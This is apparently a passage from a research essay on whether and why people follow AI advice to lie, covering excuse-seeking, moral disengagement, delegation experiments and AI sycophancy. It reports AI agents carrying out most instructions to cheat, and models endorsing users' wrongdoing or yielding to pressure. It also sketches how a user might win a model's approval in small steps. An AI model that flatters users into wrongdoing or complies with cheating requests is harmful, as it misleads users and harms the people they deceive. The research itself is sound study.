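If people use advice as an excuse, advice to lie should change behaviour more than advice to be honest, because someone tempted to lie for money has little use for a reason not to. Leib and colleagues' results fit this prediction, although the honest advice had less room to change behaviour. They also point out that honest advice can spare people regret about the profit they passed up. This would mostly benefit people who were going to be honest anyway, so it would not change what they reported.

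The account is also supposed to predict that it hardly matters whether the adviser is a person or an AI. Leib and colleagues considered three possibilities before running their experiment. Human advice might have more influence, since people are reluctant to rely on machines in ethical matters. AI advice might have more influence, since a model trained on huge amounts of human writing could seem a better guide to what most people think than one stranger. Or the two might have equal influence because they are equally good excuses. Human and AI advice had similar effects, which fits the last possibility but would also happen if the first two effects cancelled out.

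The excuse account also does not strictly require AI and human advice to have equal effects, only that the advice give people a reason they find plausible. If AI advice had not worked, a defender of the account could have replied that people consider a machine a poor excuse. The finding therefore supports the premise about AI advisers but does little to test the rest of the argument.

Chatbots can tailor their reasons to the user, and Maier and colleagues thought that language models could readily supply excuses for giving less to charity, for instance by choosing a convenient definition of fairness. In their experiment, ChatGPT approved of participants' plans much more often than human advisers did, yet donations were not detectably lower. Most participants had apparently made up their minds before the conversation, since the amounts they had said they intended to give account for roughly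 two-thirds of the variation in their final donations. Someone who is already comfortable keeping most of the money doesn't need an excuse, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea that people use advice as one.

### Looking for an adviser who will say yes

People who want an excuse will probably look for one. They might pick the adviser most likely to approve, rephrase a question after a discouraging answer, or ask again until the answer changes. This could be easy with a chatbot. Suppose it approves of the seller's silence in 30 per cent of its answers, and the answers are independent. The chance that at least one of five answers approves is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. A model that usually gives honest advice would still provide an excuse to most people who ask five times.

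Asking an assistant the same question until it gives the wanted answer is like rolling a die three times and reporting the highest number, in that the person still knows about the other results. The seller would know that the assistant had told her to disclose the collision before it told her not to. If Kunda is right that people need a justification that seems reasonable, the seller would have to find a reason to discount the earlier answers, perhaps that she had explained the situation badly.

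As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether people re-prompt an AI, or switch to a more permissive one, until it approves of a profitable lie. The closest evidence is the finding that 40 per cent of people avoid information about the harm they may cause. They are protecting an excuse they already have, which takes less effort and self-deception than looking for a new one. Köbis and colleagues' delegation study offers similar evidence, because people cheated most when they could set a machine to pursue profit without explicitly telling it to lie.

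In Babin and Chauhan's games, people were willing to pay more for human advice than for AI advice, although they were more generous after human advice. This is some evidence against the idea that people use advice as an excuse, because anyone looking for an excuse to be selfish should have preferred the AI adviser. But participants were paying for a type of adviser, and may not have expected one type to be more permissive than the other.

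A good test of whether people use advice as an excuse would let participants ask a chatbot for as many answers as they like before reporting a die roll. People looking for an excuse should stop soon after an answer that permits lying and continue after one that forbids it. People who simply want a reliable opinion should be about as likely to stop after either. The chatbot in the experiment would have to forbid lying some of the time, because ordinary chatbots may approve so readily that many users never have to ask twice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that leading models endorse users' conduct too readily, even in disputes where other people had judged the user to be in the wrong.

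### Selfish advice that brings no personal gain

The excuse account is least able to explain people who follow selfish advice but gain nothing from it. For them, G is zero in the inequality above, so no excuse can make the act worthwhile if it still harms their self-image at all.

Suppose the seller's neighbour is also selling a car and asks her whether to mention an old repair. Her assistant says not to mention it, and she passes this on, although she won't get any money from the sale. She may want her neighbour to do well, in which case she still gains something and the account can still apply. To rule this out, the car would have to belong to a stranger she doesn't care about.

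Even then, an earlier temptation could explain her behaviour, as an experiment by the economist James Konow (2000) suggests. In Spiekermann's description, participants worked in pairs, and each person stuffed ten envelopes. The experimenter credited one with 55 to 75 cents per envelope and the other with 25 to 45 cents, and told everyone the difference was arbitrary. The better-paid person then divided the total and kept 59 per cent on average, though both had done the same work.

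Next, the same people divided money between two strangers in exactly the same position. They had nothing to gain, but on average they still gave more to the stranger with the higher rate. Leaving out people whose choices did not fit the theory, 39 per cent showed this bias. A control group that had never divided money for themselves split it equally between the strangers. The deciders had apparently come to believe the rule that had earlier paid them. (Spiekermann notes that they may instead have sympathised with the stranger who resembled them.)

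So if the seller first kept quiet about her own car, she may have convinced herself that old repairs don't matter and then applied this rule to everyone. If she has never sold a car, the excuse account can't explain why she follows the advice. People do seem to follow advice in such cases, at least in the judgements they report. ChatGPT's advice changed people's judgements about sacrificing one life to save five, although they had nothing to gain from either answer, except perhaps a way out of a difficult choice.

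Leib and colleagues' experiment can't show whether people also act on unethical advice when they have nothing to gain, because higher reports always paid more. A version that paid the same for every number would test this directly. If advice to over-report still raised the average report, the participants could not have been using it as an excuse to make money. They might instead have trusted the adviser, done what they thought the experimenter wanted, or copied what they took to be normal.

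## Feeling less responsible and less guilty

The seller might have kept quiet about the collision even though she thought it was wrong, because she felt that the decision was partly her assistant's. The advice would then have made her blame herself less without changing her view of the act. Researchers who explain behaviour this way usually draw on the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement.

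### Eight ways to switch off self-blame

Bandura argued that people mostly keep to their moral standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. But people can break a standard they still hold, without condemning themselves, if they find a way to stop it from applying to the case. Bandura called this moral disengagement and described eight mechanisms for it.

| Mechanism | What the person tells themselves | The seller's version |
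|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The act serves a worthy purpose | "My children need this money." |
| Euphemistic labelling | The act has a milder name | "I'm keeping the advert short." |
| Advantageous comparison | Other people do much worse | "Some dealers wind back the mileage." |
| Displacement of responsibility | Someone else is answerable for the act | "The assistant told me to." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | So many people had a part in it that nobody is really answerable | "The garage, the website and the assistant all played a part." |
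| Distortion of consequences | The harm is small or doesn't exist | "The repair was perfect, so he loses nothing." |
| Dehumanisation | The victim is less than fully human | (none that fits) |
| Attribution of blame | The victim brought it on himself | "He should have asked." |

An assistant could supply the words for most of these. Some of the AI texts in the main advice experiment assured readers that nobody would get hurt, which is a distortion of consequences. A recommendation with no justification is enough for displacement, which only requires an adviser.

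The theory is therefore broad and includes much of what the previous section called self-serving justification. If a study finds that "moral disengagement" explains why people follow an AI, it helps to know which of the eight mechanisms the study measured.

Displacement also fits advice less obviously than it fits orders. In Bandura's account, people do things they would normally reject when a legitimate authority accepts responsibility for the consequences, as with soldiers who carry out a massacre under orders. The seller's assistant has no authority over her and has not accepted any responsibility.

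### "The AI told me to" and "it isn't really wrong"

A seller who keeps quiet may feel better because she thinks her silence is acceptable or because she blames her AI assistant. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which reason applies.

Suppose that hiding the collision would feel as bad to her as losing £2,500, and that this feeling is proportional to how responsible she thinks she is. If she puts a quarter of the responsibility on the assistant, hiding it feels only as bad as losing £1,875. That is less than the £2,000 she would gain, so she keeps quiet. An excuse that made the act itself seem a quarter less bad would have the same result.

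Justifying the act and displacing responsibility should differ in other ways, however. If she has justified her silence, she should be lenient towards another seller who hid a collision without consulting anyone, and feel free to do the same with her next car. If she has displaced responsibility, she should condemn the other seller, and she would have to ask the assistant again next time. If she regards the assistant as a mere text generator, she has nobody to blame, except perhaps the company that built it, but she could still find its arguments convincing.

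An experimenter could use this last difference by telling half of the participants, at the end of the advice, that the decision and its consequences are entirely their own. If people displace responsibility, fewer of those who read this statement should lie. If they only need a reason to think lying acceptable, the statement should have less effect, although it might still reduce lying by reminding some of them of their standards.

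### Whether other people accept the excuse

In October 2024 a lawyer submitted legal documents containing false information that favoured him. An investigation found that he had relied on AI tools, and a judge recommended a fine of $15,000. Leib and colleagues cite this case in their study of whether people are more lenient in punishing someone who acted on an AI's advice.

Sixty decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while a carbon-offset charity received 40. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or a person that recommended one of the options. A representative sample of 633 Americans then evaluated the choices. For each choice, an evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for each one spent. Evaluators knew which option the advice recommended and whether a person or an AI had written it, but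 they did not read it.

| What the decision-maker read before choosing selfishly | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| AI advice to be selfish | 4.33 |
| Human advice to be selfish | 4.35 |
| AI advice to be generous | 6.03 |
| Human advice to be generous | 6.21 |

Selfish advice reduced the decision-maker's punishment by about a fifth, from a loss of about 65p to about 52p, whether the advice came from an AI or a person. This effect is small. Its partial eta squared is 0.022, so it accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in punishment that the rest of the statistical model leaves unexplained. The partial eta squared for the difference between AI and human advice is below 0.001.

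Evaluators may have been lenient partly because they like people who take advice. They were 0.50 points kinder to generous people who had followed advice than to generous people who had ignored it. Among selfish people the gap was 1.78 points, so this general preference explains only some of the leniency.

Evaluators also divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When someone had followed selfish advice, they put human advisers at 37.79 and the AI at 35.74. Leib and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the difference is tiny (partial eta squared = 0.002).

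Evaluators held human advisers more responsible than AI advisers, but did not punish the people who followed them any less. Leib and colleagues find this puzzling and suggest several reasons, including that evaluators may not have wanted to pay for the extra punishment. Another possibility is that the gap in responsibility was too small to produce a detectable difference in punishment. When selfish people had ignored generous advice, their advisers' responsibility was rated at only about 16, so acting on advice rather than against it shifted roughly 20 points of responsibility to the adviser and was associated with 1.78 fewer points of punishment. At that rate, the two-point gap between human and AI advisers would correspond to about 0.18 points of punishment. The experiment was not precise enough to detect a difference that small, since the confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.30.

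The ratings were almost the same when the decision-maker had followed advice to be *generous*, at 37.50 for human advisers and 34.95 for the AI. Evaluators had no reason to make excuses for anyone, and there is no sign in the figures that they did. They apparently thought that an adviser shares responsibility for whatever its reader does, good or bad.

The experiment therefore shows that other people can shift some of the blame to an AI adviser. If the seller's silence came to light, her neighbours might think slightly better of her because an assistant had recommended it, and she might even count on this. But the experiment does not test displacement, which concerns how she judges herself, because the evaluators were judging strangers. There is also some evidence that people would rather share responsibility with a person than with an AI. Leib and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aschauer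 and others in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms.

### Delegation and moral distance

The largest effects in this area come from delegation. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, about 75 per cent of people who gave a machine explicit rules were honest, compared with 12 to 16 per cent of those who set only its goal. Another group chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from, in which the reports either matched the die rolls, were sometimes too high, or were all sixes. About half chose the honest set. The results were very similar in two studies, with 597 and 801 participants.

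People cheated more when they could give the machine less explicit instructions. This fits the idea of moral distance, which is how remote a person feels from a wrong act they help bring about. Someone who instructs the machine "If I roll a 2, report a 6" is plainly telling it to lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out where the profit will come from.

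It is less clear whether the dial reduced anyone's guilt. Some participants may never have pictured the lie, so they would have had no guilt to reduce. Köbis and colleagues asked about moral emotions at the end of each study but could not clearly interpret the answers.

The vagueness of the instruction seems to matter more than whether a machine receives it. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, a share similar to that with explicit rules, and people did not ask the AI to cheat significantly more than they asked the human. A fourth study used a simulated tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, people told AI agents to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents 85.0 per cent, a real but small difference.

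Human and AI agents differed far more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out roughly 60 per cent in the tax study and 95 per cent in the die-rolling one. Delegating to AI could therefore increase cheating even if people didn't ask for more of it.

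These findings don't show that people follow an AI's advice. Nobody advised the participants, and they influenced the machine rather than the reverse. Their choices show what people will do when they already want the money and have a comfortable way to get it.

Advice also creates less distance than delegation does. The seller has to face the buyer and keep quiet herself, and her assistant has just told her plainly what she would be hiding. She is more like the participants who had to spell out each lie than those who turned the dial. Vaguer advice, such as "present the car in its best light", might give her more distance. But the main advice experiment offers little support for this, because several of its AI texts were vaguer than the human ones and average reports were the same for both.

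One result from the delegation studies comes closer to displacement of responsibility. People who gave the machine explicit rules knew exactly what the lie would be, but about 25 per cent of them cheated, compared with 5 per cent of those who reported their own rolls. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this drop in honesty. The result suggests that people mind a lie less when something else tells it for them, whereas someone who takes advice still has to tell the lie themselves.

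### Guilt and the fear of being judged

People may also feel less guilty about deceiving a machine than about deceiving a person. In the research on this question, the AI is the one being lied to.

The cleanest experiment predates modern chatbots. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results, paying them two Swiss francs for each success. Half of all tosses should succeed, so if students falsely claim success on a share m of their failed tosses, the share of reported successes is p = 0.5 + 0.5m. The cheating rate is therefore m = 2p − 1. Students who reported to a recorded voice claimed 60.1 per cent successes, a cheating rate of 20.2 per cent.

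| How students reported | Who received the report | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call | The experimenter | 7.6% |
| Written chat | The experimenter | 11.8% |
| Voice call | An automated system with the experimenter's recorded voice | 20.2% |
| Online form | Nobody at the time | 23.4% |

Students cheated about three times as much on the form as in a call with a person, and hearing a recorded human voice from a machine made little difference. The gap between the form and the call was nearly identical in the two rounds of data collection, in 2013 and 2014.

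Maréchal and colleagues attribute the gap to concern about what others think. Claiming eight or more successes in ten tosses looks suspicious, since only about 5.5 per cent of honest people should get that many. This many were claimed by 8.4 per cent of those who reported to a person and 20.9 per cent of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven successes, which are easier to believe, were about equally common in both groups. Guilt could produce a similar pattern if people feel worse about telling a person a big lie than a small one, but fear of looking dishonest is the simpler explanation.

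In a second experiment, students could choose between the form and the call. They were about four percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra success they had claimed in an earlier round. Dishonest people apparently knew that they would be more comfortable if they didn't have to deal with a person.

Later work partly confirms this. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) cite Biener and Waeber's *Would I lie to you?* (2024), which found that people reported chance outcomes more honestly to a human than to a chatbot. In their own experiment, Protte and Mir Djawadi had a human or a machine check participants' reports, and fined those caught lying. Who did the checking made no significant difference when participants knew how the check worked, but they cheated more under the machine when the procedure was unclear. So the effect may depend on whether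 people can get caught. Maréchal and colleagues also mention two earlier studies that found no significant difference in honesty between telephone and computer reports.

Other studies, mostly in marketing, deal with guilt directly. *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies in which people were more inclined to behave unethically towards AI systems and robots than towards human staff. The paper attributes this to lower anticipatory guilt, the guilt a person expects to feel if they go ahead. People behaved better when the machine had humanlike features, which fits poorly with the finding that the recorded voice in Zurich had little effect.

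More recent studies broadly agree that people intend to be less honest with AI, but disagree about why. Espartel, Rohden and Araújo (2026), in *No one is watching*, list three other papers that, like Kim and colleagues, point to anticipatory guilt. Their own explanation is that people feel less judged. They asked participants to imagine that a shop's customer service had mistakenly given them an extra £200 off a laptop. In the first full study, with 128 people, the average intention to keep the money was 5.41 out of 7 when an AI had made the mistake and 4.74 when an employee had. Participants who dealt with the AI also felt less judged, which statistically accounted for the difference. The second study measured moral disengagement with three questions and found that it did not account for the difference.

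This is weak evidence against guilt or disengagement as causes. Espartel and colleagues say they ruled out anticipatory guilt, but the tests they report cover only moral disengagement and a sense of entitlement. The differences in intentions were all close to the threshold of statistical significance. The second study also reports averages and standard deviations that are impossible on the seven-point scale it describes. When participants in the last study had to choose between keeping the money and reporting the mistake, having dealt with an AI made no significant difference.

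A rival paper, *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters*, does find a role for moral disengagement. In one field study and four experiments with imagined scenarios, people behaved worse towards an AI in the role of a servant than towards one in the role of a partner. The paper's explanation is that people morally disengage in advance. But it compares two kinds of AI, so both papers could be right. People might feel less judged by any machine, and find it easier still to excuse themselves for cheating one that serves them.

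The machines in these studies did not advise anyone, and the seller deals with a human buyer whether a person or an AI advises her. The studies may still apply in one way, because people can consult an AI without anyone thinking less of them. The seller might hesitate to ask her brother whether to hide a collision, because he would then know that she was considering it. She wouldn't have that worry with an AI assistant. This could make people more likely to *seek* unethical advice from an AI, but it wouldn't make the advice more persuasive.

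It also helps explain why human and AI advice had the same effect in the main experiment. Participants read a text and typed their report into a website, so neither a human adviser nor the model could watch them. The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues was a better test of fear of judgement, because people discussed their plans with a human adviser or with ChatGPT. People gave slightly more after talking to a human, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

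### The responsibility that people kept

The main advice experiment seems to be evidence against displacement of responsibility. Participants who had read advice to lie assigned themselves about three-quarters of the responsibility, and how they divided it did not predict what they reported.

The first of these findings is only weak evidence against the explanation. A person who is torn may need to give away only a little responsibility, like the seller in the example, who put a quarter of it on her assistant. The average also includes people who ignored the advice. Suppose that 40 per cent of participants lied because of the advice and gave the adviser 36 points out of 100, while the rest gave it 17. This is roughly how evaluators in the punishment experiment treated people who followed advice and people who didn't. The average would then be about 25, close to the 26 that participants gave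 the AI.

The second finding also has a weakness, because the regression included both people who had read advice to be honest and people who had read advice to lie. If people who follow either kind of advice assign the adviser more responsibility, high ratings would go with honest reports in one group and inflated reports in the other. These patterns would partly cancel out, making the rating appear unrelated to lying. A fairer test would include only people who had read advice to lie.

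The scale may also miss what it is meant to measure. People use it to split a fixed amount of responsibility between themselves and the adviser. Someone who feels that nobody did anything very serious has less to feel guilty about but little reason to move the slider. Others may blame the adviser but be embarrassed to admit it.

Participants held the AI no more responsible after advice to lie than after advice to be honest. This is harder to reconcile with displacement, because if people shift blame when they need to, they should shift more of it when they have something to be blamed for. Advice to lie did, however, lead participants to rate over-reporting as more justifiable, so they reported finding the lie less wrong rather than finding the AI more responsible for it.

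The guilt ratings don't give much support to the theory that people shift blame to the AI either. Lying roughly doubled when the AI advised it, while average guilt rose only from 8 to 11 out of 100, so people may have felt less guilty about each lie. But people advised to be honest also reported less guilt than people given no advice, although both groups lied about equally. Blame-shifting doesn't explain this difference, and differences of a few points may be mostly noise.

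People felt so little guilt that they had little to shift onto an adviser. The seller, by contrast, would be taking £2,000 from a man standing in front of her, so she would have far more reason to want someone else to blame.

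## AI that agrees with its user

In the example so far, the assistant suggested hiding the collision. The seller could just as easily have suggested it herself: "The repair was perfect, so I'm leaving the collision out of the advert. That's fair, isn't it?" A sycophantic assistant would say yes. It wouldn't have to persuade her, because the plan is hers. It wouldn't need any tendency to recommend deception either, since it would also have praised a plan to tell every buyer about the collision.

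Sycophancy should therefore affect people differently from advice to lie. The advice in the main experiment pushed readers towards higher reports, whereas an agreeable adviser should push each person further in the direction they already lean. The average across all users might not change, even if those leaning towards a wrong act became more likely to commit it.

Early research on sycophancy mostly looked at whether models agree with false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France." In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. This can even mean contradicting the user, since someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" may hope to hear that they did what was right for them. The paper first appeared in October 2025,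 and *Science* published an expanded version in March 2026.

### How often models endorse what users did

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and calculated how often each one endorsed what the user had done:

endorsement rate = approving responses / (approving responses + disapproving responses)

On 3,027 requests for personal advice, people's rate of endorsing the user was 39 per cent, based on popular Reddit replies and professional columnists' answers. *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, from the news site The Decoder, reports that the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher, which implies an average of about 87 per cent. Both The Decoder and Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) report that models endorsed users "49%" more often than people did. That figure appears to be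 a difference in percentage points, in which case the models endorsed users more than twice as often on these requests. The rate excludes responses that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which were the majority, so only 885 responses counted for the typical model.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts whose top reply said the writer had. On average, models found the writer not at fault in 51 per cent of these cases, ranging from 18 per cent for Gemini to 79 per cent for Qwen. That average is high, even allowing for the occasional disagreement with Reddit expected of any independent judge. A third set contained more than 6,000 statements about potentially harmful conduct, including deceit, and models endorsed the conduct in 47 per cent of cases. This set had no human comparison.

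The approval often sounds neutral. One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The model called it "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

These tests date from 2025, but newer models behave similarly. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) told 102 models from 17 companies which way a user was leaning on various decisions. The models included those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and this tendency has not clearly grown or shrunk since 2024.

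### The experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how such approval affects people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves as the person at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum, then read an AI response saying they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own, such as one about leaving someone out, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

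Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising. They also rated the AI. The table gives the estimated difference in ratings between the flattering and the critical AI. Most questions used seven-point scales, but those about trust used scales from 0 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
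| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's responses | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |

When the AI told people they were right, they were more convinced of it, were less willing to make amends, and thought better of the AI. They described the flattering AI as objective about as often as the critical one. In the Science version, which had 2,405 participants in total, 75 per cent of people who received critical responses apologised or admitted fault in a letter to the other party, compared with 50 per cent of those who received flattering ones. The critical AI also mentioned the other person and their point of view more often, which may partly explain the difference.

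The main weakness of these experiments is that the AI in the comparison group condemned the user, so they can't show how much of the gap between the groups is due to flattery and how much to criticism. A later result suggests that criticism may matter a good deal. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 1,099 people that compared a flattering AI with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, the flattering AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't refute the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who asked different questions.

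The conflicts were also in the past, so the AI's approval can't have caused the behaviour it approved of. The seller would be in a similar position if she asked, after the sale, whether to ring the buyer and tell him about the collision. The experiments suggest that a flattering assistant would make her less inclined to ring him than a critical one would, but they don't show that it would have made her more likely to hide the collision in the first place.

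### Ordinary chatbots compared with no chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann did study decisions people had not yet made, and their results go against the common fear. Each of 1,510 Americans faced ten decisions from a set of 30, most with money at stake. In one, another player had to guess a value they didn't know. Participants earned more the higher the guess, and could reveal the value or hide it, much as the seller can hide the collision.

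Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided straight away, chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or chatted with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's initial leaning. If participants had taken these considerations at face value, the views of those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart.

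Without a chat, the average choices of the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had expected the gap to grow. The more sycophantic chatbot, which gave supporting considerations 77 per cent of the time, left the gap about the same as without a chat.

Making the chatbot agree more cancelled out the moderating effect of the ordinary version, so agreement does influence people. This is compatible with what Cheng and colleagues found. The dispute is over whether ordinary AI advice makes people more extreme than no advice, which the earlier experiments could not settle because they had no group without an AI.

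The result is only mildly reassuring about unethical behaviour. The pattern was not detectably different in decisions with a moral element, but people's choices can move closer together without becoming more ethical. Across all the decisions, people on both sides moved by about the same amount. After talking to a chatbot, a seller leaning towards silence might become a little more honest, and one leaning towards disclosure might become a little less so.

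Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to flatter them and make allowances for it. Suppose that an assistant approves of 90 per cent of acceptable plans and 50 per cent of unacceptable ones, and that the seller thinks her plan is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable. If she knows these figures, its approval should raise her estimate of the chance that the plan is acceptable to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64 per cent, and its disapproval should lower it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17 per cent. But if she wrongly believes that the assistant approves of just 10 per cent of unacceptable plans, its approval will raise her estimate to 90 per cent.

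Consistent with this, the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly, although they may differ from less frequent users in other ways. The explanation also assumes the seller wants to know whether her plan is acceptable. If she wants an excuse, she has little reason to discount flattery.

### Pushing for permission

Sometimes an assistant objects at first and the user pushes back. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how nine models respond to pressure on 2,000 moral and 1,000 factual questions, each with two possible answers. They compared each model's first answer with the one it gave when told that leading experts, or nearly everyone, favoured one option. They called a nudge harmful if it pointed away from a correct first answer and helpful if it pointed away from a wrong one. An answer to a moral question counted as correct if it matched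 the label in a standard set of test questions.

On factual questions, the models gave way to helpful nudges more often than harmful ones (40.2 per cent against 31.8 per cent), but on moral questions they gave way to both about equally often (36.8 per cent against 37.1 per cent).

If these figures apply to users who push for permission, those users learn almost nothing from getting it. Suppose the seller and her assistant disagree, and each is equally likely to be right. If the assistant then gives way, the chance that the seller was right is 36.8 / (36.8 + 37.1), or 49.8 per cent, almost the same as before. On a factual question the chance would be 56 per cent, which is not much better.

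But the moral result may have arisen because the models were doing no better than guessing. Before any nudge, they matched the moral labels only 50.3 per cent of the time. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, it should abandon correct and incorrect answers equally often. Kim and Flanigan found the same pattern in questions on which at least seven of the nine models agreed, but their counts imply that the models matched the labels only about 51 per cent of the time on those questions too. The test therefore provides little evidence about moral questions that models can answer, which probably include whether a seller may deceive a buyer.

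The nudges also cited experts and majorities rather than a user's wishes, and how often models followed them varied widely. GPT-4o followed 13 per cent of harmful moral nudges and the smaller GPT-4o-mini followed 68 per cent, though both models are now old.

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models, including some newer ones, rate moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then read an argument for a different position. The models generally moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way towards that position when it was one or two points from their own, but only 7 to 24 per cent when it was four or more points away. Wang and Koch tested single arguments, not a series of requests, but the seller might get further by asking for permission in small steps: first to leave the collision out of the advert, then not to bring it up, then to be vague if a buyer asks. Models were also easier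 to move when they were told that the new position was their own earlier answer, so it might also help her to tell the assistant that it had already agreed.

A user may not need to push an AI system to agree with her, since she chooses how to describe the conflict. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini two accounts of each of 1,591 conflicts, one from either side. In 24.6 per cent of the conflicts, the model told both parties that they were not at fault. Some conflicts are nobody's fault, so not all of these verdicts are mistakes.

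### Confidence, trust and the approval of others

An assistant's approval could influence the seller in at least three ways. She might become more confident in a judgement she had already made. She might trust the assistant more, and therefore give more weight to what it says next. Or she might take its approval as a sign that other people would approve, and worry less about what her friends would think if they found out.

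In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants' sense of being right and their trust in the AI rose together, so either could have caused the other. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to lower trust alone. All 2,610 participants discussed a conflict with the same flattering model, and some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning reduced trust in the model's morals by 0.18 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends.

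That is some evidence that flattery doesn't work mainly through trust, but it is weak because the warning reduced trust only a little. The warning reduced people's feeling of being right by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03. A fall as large as the fall in trust would be just within that range.

In the Science version, people who believed a response came from an AI trusted it less than people who believed it came from a human, but it influenced them just as much. However, flattery had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective.

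Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite experiments by Rathje and others in which flattering chatbots made people more certain and more extreme in their attitudes. But Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect on attitudes in those experiments. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to a flattering AI felt more certain of their views than those who talked to a challenging one, but not detectably more certain than those who talked to a neutral one. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss political topics with different versions of a chatbot. Confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and in 3.6 per cent of discussions with the ordinary version. Disagreement may therefore lower people's confidence more than agreement raises it.

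There is hardly any evidence on whether people take an AI's approval as a sign that others would approve. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants to guess what others had chosen, and people with opposite leanings made more similar guesses after a chat with the ordinary chatbot. Its agreement evidently didn't persuade people that more of the others agreed with them. But these guesses were about what others do, and the seller could think that most people hide old repairs and still expect her friends to disapprove. An experimenter could ask participants, before and after the AI approves of their plan, how they think a stranger would judge them.

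### Flattering friends and less agreeable models

Friends flatter too. Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots with strangers and columnists, who have less reason than a friend to be kind, so the comparison doesn't show that chatbots are more indulgent than friends. Flattering responses also had the same influence whether people thought a human or an AI had written them, so a friend who said the same things might do just as much harm.

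People's expectations may explain the difference. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants said validation mattered much more to them from someone close than from an AI. People may know that a friend is taking their side and ask a chatbot because they want an outsider's opinion. Chatbots may also partly replace friends as advisers. After three weeks, users of the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family.

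Many users would rather have an AI that doesn't flatter them. When 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, just over half (54.6 per cent) wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. People also don't seem to want more flattery than they already get. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

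Developers can make models less agreeable, and even changing their instructions has some effect. According to Stanford, making a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. The accuracy-first version in Naveed and Fain's study validated users in 50 per cent of its responses to personal and social questions, compared with 78 per cent for the ordinary version. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer to a factual question, the accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary version. But it still told both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault in 19.4 per cent of cases, only about five percentage points less often than the ordinary version.

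On five-point scales, users rated the chatbot instructed to disagree more often 0.78 points lower than the ordinary version for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The instructions may also have changed the chatbot's tone, so it isn't clear whether the tone or the disagreement lowered the ratings. If it was the tone, a model could perhaps disagree more without losing users.

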